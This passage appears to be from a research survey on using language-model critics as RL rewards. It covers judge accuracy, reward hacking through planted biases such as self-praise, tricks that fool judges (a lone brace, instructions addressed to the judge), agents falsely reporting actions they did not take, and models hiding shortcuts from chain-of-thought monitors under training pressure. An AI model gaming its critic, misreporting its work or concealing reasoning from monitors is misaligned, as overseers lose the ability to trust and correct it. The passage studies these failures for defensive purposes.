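| Gemma4-4B | 0.62 | 0.85 |
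| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The judge was good at recognising success in most retail conversations but little better than chance in some airline conversations. Each agent attempted only 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, so the figures are imprecise, especially for airline tasks. Because agents attempted each task only once, the scores may partly reflect how well the judge recognises hard tasks.

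Oh and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't rely on a critic reading the trajectory. It measures how much more likely the agent's words are under the final model than under an earlier version from before reinforcement learning. This score beat Claude for three of the four agents on airline tasks but lost to Claude for three of the four on retail tasks.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

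*AJ-Bench* measures how much it helps a judge to look for evidence beyond the log. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories in three areas: web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the last two, the researchers replayed the recorded actions to restore the environment to its final state, so a judge with tools could open the files or query the database. For web research, the judge could browse the web.

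| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | Not tested |

Tools improved DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini by about 13 points each. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, and GPT-5 mini came close to it. GPT-5 mini gained most where the log contains little information about the result, with gains of 31 points on presentations and 2 on one type of database. More rounds of checking also helped, but more reasoning did not always. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0% at medium reasoning effort and 73.8% at high.

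If half the attempts were good, a judge that passed all of them would have an F1 of 67%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The main results also don't separate false passes from false fails, so they don't show which the tools reduced. Still, the experiment supports giving critics access to evidence. In the web research part, which covers knowledge from outside the trajectory, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 9 points on broad searches and 19 on deep ones.

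Judges are much more lenient when they see only the result. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 114 long computer tasks. A judge that saw only the finished files passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of tasks, while one that also inspected the trajectory, screenshots and logs passed it on 33.3%. If the stricter judge was right, about 38% of the first judge's passes were false. However, part of the gap comes from an extra rule that the stricter judge applied, which gave zero to any attempt with strong evidence of a forbidden shortcut, such as a fabricated screenshot.

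### Correct answers without evidence

An agent can also reach an acceptable answer without checking anything. The refund agent might guess that the kettle is too old and correctly refuse. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to catch this. It has 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites, each with a list of the facts an agent must see to justify its answer. For example, to answer a question about compact furniture for guests, the agent must find out whether the item can serve as a bed and how big it is. The lists serve as a small knowledge source for the judge. They are fairly reproducible, since two people working separately wrote equivalent lists for 48 of 50 tasks.

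The judge first checks whether the answer completes the task, then whether the agent saw the required facts, and finally whether those facts support the answer's main claims. Each column in the table adds a requirement to those in the previous column. The figures are for the 70 English tasks.

| Agent | Task completed | Required evidence also seen | Claims also supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
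| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |

Claude completes more tasks than GPT but gives far fewer fully supported answers. A critic that checked only for completion would therefore reward many unsupported claims. In one case, an agent's search returned only loosely related pages, but the agent reported that the health site WebMD recognises burnout as a medical condition.

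The judge agreed with people on 91.3% of 126 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.86. Three people also reviewed 27 attempts in which, according to the judge, Gemini had completed the task without seeing the required evidence. All three found that evidence was missing in 25 of them. This suggests that the judge is seldom wrong when it reports missing evidence, but the check did not measure how often it passes an answer that lacks evidence.

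### Why long trajectories are hard

In WeaveBench, the best attempts use a median of 76 tool calls, and some agents take hundreds of steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that judging such an attempt requires following how each step depends on earlier ones. A critic also has to find the few details that matter, such as a delivery date that may appear on only one line of one look-up in a long refund conversation.

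Surrounding material can mislead a judge even when its input includes the decisive detail. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 123 computer tasks whose success could be judged from a single screenshot and always included that screenshot in the input. As they added other screenshots from the same trajectory, the judge's F1 fell from 68% to 61%. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop, so the cause was the content of the extra screenshots, not the length of the input. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the extra screenshots made the judge more likely to pass failed attempts. The experiment tested only one small judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger one might be less affected.

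Nam and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having their judge first write down the relevant evidence from the screenshots, then decide from those notes. The table shows how often the same model agreed with people when given the trajectory in different forms.

| What the judge reads | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes on the evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
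| A sample of screenshots from the whole trajectory | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Screenshots in groups of eight | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The form of the record mattered much more than its length, at least up to 50 steps. Note-taking also introduces errors. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes left out the relevant details, so the judge could not confirm it.

### How SeekJudge searches the record

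Wan and colleagues built their judge around the same idea. One 9-billion-parameter model plays four roles:

1. For each step, the Condense role compares the screenshots before and after the action and writes a short note on what changed.
2. The Ground role works out which button or field the action hit.
3. The Seek role reads the resulting text timeline. If it needs more evidence, it chooses a screenshot and asks a specific question about it.
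4. The Analyze role answers that question from that screenshot alone.

The last two roles can repeat their exchange for up to eight rounds. The Seek role then classifies every step and scores the attempt on seven scales, including progress toward the goal and how reliable the evidence is for success and for failure. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one number. No part of the system consults a manual or rulebook.

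To test the critic, the researchers labelled 278 trajectories from 177 applications, choosing cases that the system's larger teacher models had found unclear. The table also includes results on AgentRewardBench. CUAJudge is an earlier judge that reads many screenshots at once, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Judge | Hard cases: precision | Hard cases: recall | AgentRewardBench: precision | AgentRewardBench: recall |
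|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5 mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

SeekJudge has the best F1 of the small judges because of its higher recall, but nearly a third of its passes on the hard cases are false. Codex has the highest precision but costs about a hundred times as much to run. The expert saw the same material as the judges and still disagreed with about a fifth of the final labels, so some of these cases may be impossible to decide from the record alone.

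Judging single steps is much harder than judging whole trajectories. SeekJudge found only 33% of the wrong steps, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were actually wrong. Methods that divide credit among steps, such as DRACO, depend on these judgements. When Wan and colleagues scored each step separately during training, success rates changed by −10.0 to +10.3 points, with no consistent gain.

### SeekJudge as a training reward

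The researchers trained two agents with GRPO on tasks in Chrome, presentation software and the operating system. They compared four sources of reward and used programmatic checks to measure success on new tasks.

| Reward during training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checks | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis, another judge | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

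Agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher on average than those trained with programmatic checks, even though the checks were also used to compute the final score. Agents trained with the checks had the highest success on the training tasks, so they may have overfit to those tasks. The checks may also be wrong in some cases. In a separate comparison, Codex and programmatic checks disagreed about 71 trajectories, and a person who did not know the source of each verdict agreed with Codex on 48 of them.

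Two things weaken the result. Each group of applications had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and the 3.3-point lead has an estimated standard error of 1.15 points. The training also depended on the programmatic checks' outcome labels, because the researchers had fitted the final scoring formula to about 1,000 attempts labelled by those checks. In the one setting where the researchers used a formula fitted to other data, SeekJudge still beat the checks by 6.1 points.

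### Small judges with task rubrics

A better description of the task can matter more than a stronger judge. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* tested this with ATLAS, a system for training agents to use large collections of tools. GPT-5 wrote the task rubrics without seeing any attempts. The rubrics covered whether the agent did what was asked, chose suitable tools, used their results faithfully and entered the right parameters.

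During training, the judge was either GPT-4o or the smaller Qwen3-30B, using either the rubric or generic instructions. Another model, o4-mini, then scored the trained agents from 0 to 10 on how well they completed new tasks.

| Judge and instructions | Qwen2.5-7B agent | Qwen3-4B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 2.33 | 2.73 |
| GPT-4o, generic | 3.02 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-30B, generic | 2.84 | 3.12 |
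| GPT-4o, rubric | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Qwen3-30B, rubric | 3.18 | 3.87 |

With generic instructions, both agents did better when GPT-4o was the judge. With rubrics, they did better with the smaller judge, though the difference was clear only for the 4-billion-parameter agent. A rubric may help because the judge applies the same criteria to every attempt at a task, which makes the attempts easier to compare. But the study measured the agents' performance, not the accuracy of the verdicts, so the smaller judge may have been more accurate or may only have spread its scores in a way that suited GRPO. No programmatic check or human panel confirmed o4-mini's scores.

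### How errors enter the update

Bhattarai and colleagues also calculate how far independent errors on separate criteria cancel out. They do so for graded single answers, but the same algebra applies to trajectories. Let $\alpha_j$ be criterion $j$'s share of the total weight, and suppose the critic's errors on different criteria are independent, average zero and have variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the error in the reward is then

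$$\tau^2 \sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

With eight equally weighted criteria, the variance is $\tau^2/8$, and the typical error is about 35% as large as with one criterion. Unequal weights reduce this benefit. For example, three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 average out noise only as well as 2.6 equally weighted ones.

The benefit also shrinks when errors go together. If every pair of errors has correlation $q$, the variance for $M$ equally weighted criteria is

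$$\tau^2\,\frac{1 + (M-1)\,q}{M}$$

With eight criteria and a correlation of 0.5, 56% of the original variance remains, and with a correlation of 1, all of it does. A single mistake can cause errors on several criteria. For example, if the critic accepts the refund agent's false report of refusing the refund, it may pass the criteria for the refusal, the explanation and the honest closing message.

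A single wrong verdict can reverse the direction of training on an attempt. In the third of the four attempts in the earlier kettle example, the agent looked up the delivery date but then promised a refund, so the attempt passed two criteria and failed two. Suppose the agent also wrote in its closing note that the return window had expired, and the critic mistook this for a refusal. The attempt would then pass three criteria and fail one, and its reward would rise from 0 to 0.5. The group's mean would rise only from 0.25 to 0.375, so the attempt would move from below the mean to above it. The standard deviation would fall from 0.559 to 0.545.

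| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with correct verdicts | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Advantage with correct verdicts | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Reward with one false pass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Advantage with one false pass | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | −1.61 |

The third attempt's advantage rises from −0.45 to (0.5 − 0.375)/0.545, or about +0.23, so training now reinforces the false promise. It is reinforced exactly as strongly as the second attempt, which correctly refused the refund and whose advantage has halved. DRACO's step credit would not prevent this, because the closing note would receive part of the credit for the refusal it never made.

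Errors like this may be common with a weak critic. DRACO's early self-judge seemed to wrongly pass about 30% of failed criteria. If a critic had that error rate and its errors were independent, an attempt with two failures would get at least one false pass about half the time. Over thousands of attempts, random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors usually remain.

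## Exploiting the critic's biases

The fourth premise of the argument is that a critic stays accurate once an agent trains against it. This premise fails when the agent can trigger one of the critic's biases, because training then rewards the agent for triggering it. An agent can also exploit missing criteria or leaked answers, even if the critic makes no mistakes. Most experiments on critics' biases train models to write single answers, so they test how critics apply written criteria but not how critics read trajectories.

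### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score for an answer $y$ into three parts:

$$J(y) = q(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. In this notation, reward hacking is a period of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $q$ stalls or falls.

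GRPO compares each score with the average of its group, so the three parts separate again:

$$J_i - \bar J = (q_i - \bar q) + (B_i - \bar B) + (\epsilon_i - \bar\epsilon)$$

If the critic inflates every attempt's score by the same amount, $B_i - \bar B$ is zero and the bias cancels out. But suppose the critic adds 0.5 whenever the refund agent's closing note praises its own work. In the kettle case, two attempts correctly refuse the refund and two promise it. One of the attempts that promise the refund ends with a note praising itself for following the rulebook.

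| Attempt | True quality | Bias | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the refund | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Refuses the refund | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Promises the refund | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.69 |
| Promises the refund and praises itself | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.91 |

Training reinforces the self-praising false promise more than twice as strongly as a correct refusal. If all four attempts contained the praise, the bonus would cancel and the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1, as with an unbiased critic. But the praise would remain, because any attempt without it would score half a point lower.

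For a bonus of $b$, the average benefit of including the praise is

$$b + \mathrm{mean}(q \mid \text{praise}) - \mathrm{mean}(q \mid \text{no praise})$$

With a bonus of 0.5 for praise, attempts that contain it score higher on average unless they are otherwise worse by more than 0.5. The agent also has to produce some praise by chance before training can reinforce it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

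### Planting a bias

With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe $q$ and $B$ separately. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they plant the bias themselves. A clean judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and returns 1 if it is present and 0 otherwise. The reward is the clean score plus half the second judge's score. Both judges run on Qwen3.5-27B.

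The experiment used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write single answers. The prompts came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Each training run contained one of four planted features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout.

Wang and colleagues measured the average difference between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. They date the start of hacking to the first step where both exceed a threshold. Because any one choice of thresholds is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result.

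Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench, perhaps because the model almost never produced these features there.

The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in bad answers. The last column gives scores on a benchmark related to the training task (IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench for the medical questions).

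| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Untrained model | – | – | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Untrained model | – | – | 42.8 |
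| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

On both sets of prompts, hacking started later when the feature was more common in bad answers. This fits the formula for the benefit of praise, since the lower quality of those answers offsets part of the bonus. The order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus size. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, leaving the model worse than before training on both benchmarks. Perhaps training also reinforced the poor answers that came with the praise.

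Once the model found a habit, it spread more slowly if it was harder to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B could use the required words every time but managed the fixed layout in only 66% of answers. The share of top-scoring answers with that layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus, while the other features spread much faster.

Success in a short training run is weak evidence that a critic would remain reliable in a long one, because hacking can begin late. DRACO's agents did as well as an agent trained on true outcomes, but they trained for only 100 updates. Four of CHERRL's six cases of hacking began after step 100, though steps in the two studies are not equivalent.

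CHERRL's clean score also only approximates true quality, because the clean judge has biases of its own. Another judge used as the reference may even share the planted bias, in which case it would miss the hacking. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias.

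### Detecting hacking from the training log

Developers who train against an ordinary critic have no unbiased score to monitor. Wang and colleagues built a detector that doesn't need one, a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and rewards logged at each training step. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and writes code to measure how often it appears. It then narrows down the step at which the shortcut became established.

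On the six runs with hacking, the best version of the detector missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed layout, which spread so gradually that its starting point is uncertain by more than 100 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by 33 steps on average running on the same underlying model, so the specialised procedure helped. With Anthropic's models, Claude Code missed by 45 to 70 steps.

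A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing them, found no hacking in three of the six runs. It read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and giving it the rewards did not help. A single medical answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when most answers end that way.

All six logs contained hacking, so these results do not measure false alarms. The detector was also tested on finished runs, each with a single planted bias. A developer would want a warning during training, when several biases may be present.

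### Predicting which loophole a model will find

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies flaws that judges already had. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict on each single answer as the only reward. The judge's only knowledge source was the correct answer, which it compared with the model's. One judge built for this job still accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%.

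Their predictor, exposure, is the number of times per training step that the model can expect a reward for a given trick at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = N \, p \, f$$

A trick's exposure is $Npf$, where $N$ is the number of answers per step (here 256), $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that use the trick, and $f$ is the judge's false-pass rate for it. A trick that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7, so the model should find it later or not at all.

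Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of trick, including empty symbols, false claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the judge. The original model used them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too rarely to learn from. They therefore taught it the tricks first, in a short round of imitation training that replaced some of its correct answers with tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated the shares between runs so that a trick's frequency did not depend on how well it fooled the judge.

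They then did 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. They checked the answers with ordinary code but did not use those checks in the reward. They counted a trick as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

In all 12 runs where the model exploited a trick, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. That trick had the highest false-pass rate in only six of these runs, and was the one the model used most often in only two.

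For further tests, the researchers recorded their predictions before training. In six runs, they taught the model only two tricks, chosen so that either the false-pass rate or the frequency of use gave a different prediction from exposure. Exposure gave the correct prediction in all six. In four other runs, they blocked one trick with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it. Exposure correctly predicted which trick the model would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-pass rate alone was wrong in all four.

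In the case where the prediction failed, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time and the model's answers overall 26% of the time, so the trick had almost no advantage over an average answer. A trick spreads only if it scores above the group's average, which is also why a fixed bias is harmless.

That condition also explains why all the exploitation happened on hard problems. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

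$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted trick was therefore worth about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one.

A judge's accuracy on a standard test was a poor predictor of whether the trained model would exploit it. The judge that often accepted a lone brace was 97.9% accurate on the test, and the trained model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model this judge was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but it accepted the brace on only 13% of problems, and the trained model exploited it in one run of three. One critic can therefore satisfy the third premise better than another but the fourth premise worse.

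When the researchers blocked the trick that had dominated an earlier run, the model found another, and exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later. Even without blocking, a trick with a higher false-pass rate sometimes replaced the first one. Exposure at the start of training does not predict these later switches.

Developers could run this audit before training by sampling the starting agent's attempts and testing the critic on each suspicious pattern. But the audit covers only patterns that someone has thought to list, and a larger model may discover others. Lyu and colleagues also had to teach their small model the tricks, because it exploited none of them in three runs without this step.

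Agents that act over several steps may make false claims without being trained to. Advani found that nearly half of failed airline and retail attempts ended with the agent claiming an action that had not happened. Suppose a critic passes 10% of attempts that contain a false claim. Training with this critic should make false claims rarer on a task where it passes half of all attempts, but more common on a task so hard that it passes only 5%.

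### Hiding criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to make a critic harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write single answers to medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini marked each answer on a rubric of about 30 criteria. Many criteria, such as being well organised, recur across questions, so a model can earn reward on all of those questions with the same trick.

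To measure hacking, they tested the model every 20 steps on separate benchmarks with different rubrics. GPT-4o mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, which makes it too expensive to grade every training answer but affordable for occasional tests.

In ordinary training on medical questions, the largest model's scores from both judges rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. On science questions, the reference judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

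The size of the gap is weak evidence because one judge may simply be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness would only shift one curve up or down, not make one fall while the other rises. The reference judge's errors might still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues examined the answers and found that late ones consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. GPT-4o mini's errors were also almost entirely on the lenient side. At step 600 on the medical benchmark, 41.5% of its verdicts were passes where the reference judge gave a fail, and 2.5% were the reverse.

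Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share of the criteria at each step and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R(y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

For criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the weight, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it does not. All 16 answers to a question are graded on the same criteria because GRPO compares their rewards, and it would be unfair to compare an answer graded on accuracy with one graded on layout. The critic still marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout takes no extra compute.

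On average, dropout favours the same answers as the full rubric, but it makes some answers' advantages vary more. Suppose two answers each lead their group by three points, one from a single criterion and the other from three criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, the first lead becomes either three points or zero, while the second is one or two points three-quarters of the time. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier signal than a real improvement that satisfies several. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

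The table gives the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and benchmark | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

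Dropout helped in most cases, and the scores on the training rubrics hardly changed. The largest medical model did slightly worse with about 60% of the criteria dropped than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group also made it worse.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because a trick that satisfies one usually satisfies the other. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which raised the reference judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

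These gains are small compared with the decline that dropout is meant to prevent. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The two peaks were about the same. Stopping training at the peak would preserve far more quality than dropout does, but a developer needs a reference judge to identify the peak.

Some of the gains may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setup only once. They repeated only one dropout run, with a 4-billion-parameter medical model, and the two results were 23.1% and 26.2%. That difference is as large as any of the gains on medical questions. The gains of six and seven points on science are more convincing.

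Dropout probably also works only against tricks that satisfy one or a few criteria. When the refund agent's false report of a refusal earns false passes on several criteria, the attempt scores well whichever of those criteria are counted. Dropout also wouldn't remove Wang and colleagues' planted bonus, because it applied to the whole answer.

### A training score that falls

A score can rise and then fall for reasons other than hacking. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present open-source software for grading with rubrics and demonstrate it in one training run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write single answers to about 320 prompts, each with around seven expert-written criteria. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rewards, at a total cost of about $12.

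The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two passes. This score is the reward itself, which a model exploiting its critic would keep high while true quality dropped. Unstable training is a more plausible explanation for the decline, though a single run is not enough to confirm it.

The run shows how hard it is to tell whether a modest gain is real. On 81 other prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, but the researchers chose that checkpoint using the same 81 prompts, which biases the result upward. When GPT-5.4 mini graded newly generated answers from the same two models, the gain shrank to 0.023, which chance could easily explain. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether the original gain depended on Gemini's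 preferences.

### Critics that score the agent's reasoning

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by o3-mini, a stronger model working as a multi-step coding agent. GPT-4o could catch far more hacking when it read the agent's written reasoning than when it read only the actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the agents more capable and better aligned, as long as training did not optimise against the monitor too hard.

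An agent can avoid a penalty by behaving better or by leaving evidence of bad behavior out of its reasoning. Suppose two refund attempts end with the same false promise. In one, the agent admits in its notes that no refund has gone through and that the customer probably won't check. The critic fails that attempt but passes the other, which has no such note, so honest reasoning carries a negative bias in the score model. GRPO then makes the admission less likely and the false promise more likely.

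Google found evidence of this in a small, non-product training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

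The 61% drop overstates the change in behaviour. The model talked about shortcuts much less by the end of training, but if the features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts, it took 126 for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed shortcuts fell only from 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. The whole increase was therefore in shortcuts that a reader of the model's reasoning would miss.

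In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the tasks took one step or several, and a single small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

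A critic that supplies rewards should therefore not see the agent's private reasoning. It can still read the rest of the trajectory. In the kettle case, that is enough to catch the false promise, because the log contains no refund. A separate monitor can read the reasoning, as long as its verdicts never affect the reward. If the monitor finds a shortcut that the critic missed, developers can correct the critic's instructions or add a programmatic check.

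A critic that cannot see the agent's reasoning will miss faults that show up only there. A refund agent that guesses the delivery date correctly may take the same actions as one that read it in an earlier message, so the critic would pass some attempts that succeeded by luck. Hiding the reasoning from the critic may still be worthwhile, because showing it could train the agent to conceal its reasoning, and developers would then lose their best way to notice that the critic has stopped working.

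## Exploiting gaps in the criteria and the sources

A critic that correctly applies its criteria and sources can still reward bad behaviour if they are faulty. The table shows four such faults in the kettle case, where the request was made after 41 days, past the 30-day limit.

| Fault | Example | What training then rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion is missing | The rubric covers the look-up, the refusal and the explanation, but not other promises | Refusing the refund and promising a voucher that does not exist |
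| The source is wrong or out of date | The shop now allows 45 days, but the critic has the old rulebook | Refusing a refund that the shop owes |
| The critic overrides the source | The critic believes that shops must accept returns for 60 days | Issuing a refund that the rulebook forbids |
| The agent can read or alter what the critic relies on | The agent's tools can open a file of expected answers | Copying the answer without checking the order |

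A critic that overrides its source affects the agent in much the same way as a wrong source does.

### Missing criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished a critic's wrong verdicts from gaps in its rubric. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write single answers to medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. The critic was either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models served as reference judges.

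To measure wrong verdicts, the researchers calculated every 25 steps what share of the criteria that the critic had newly begun to pass were rejected by all three reference judges. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o mini as the critic but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, so a better critic removed most of this problem.

Training the medical model with GPT-OSS-120B did not remove the gaps in the rubric. The reference judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. They also rated the answers on seven-point scales.

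| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 30% chance of containing an error. If no criterion covers errors, the sentence raises the expected score by 0.5 points. If a criterion deducts 2 points for an error, the sentence lowers the expected score by 0.1 points. The trained model's answers did become longer and contain more claims, including more false ones.

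Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and trained each setup only once. Judges without a rubric may also dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would, though the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

An outside benchmark can have the same gap. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the stronger critic kept rising until the end of training. But 76% of HealthBench's weight also rewards responses for what they include, and on HealthBench too, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

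The study also proposes a way to monitor training without reference judges. The model writes answers $o$ to a question $x$ with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, and the researchers compute the average per token of

$$\log p(o \mid x) - \log p(o \mid x, C)$$

A value near zero means that the model already behaves as if it could see the rubric. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' rubric scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. However, it cannot reveal a missing criterion. With the stronger critic, the measure kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

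Rubric Dropout cannot help either, because it hides existing criteria and does not add missing ones. DRACO's critic adds criteria as it reads the agent's attempts, so it could add one about invented vouchers if it identifies the voucher as a fault.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that uses language models to attack the rubric for each request and repair its gaps before training begins.

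1. A model writes a first rubric from the user's request.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
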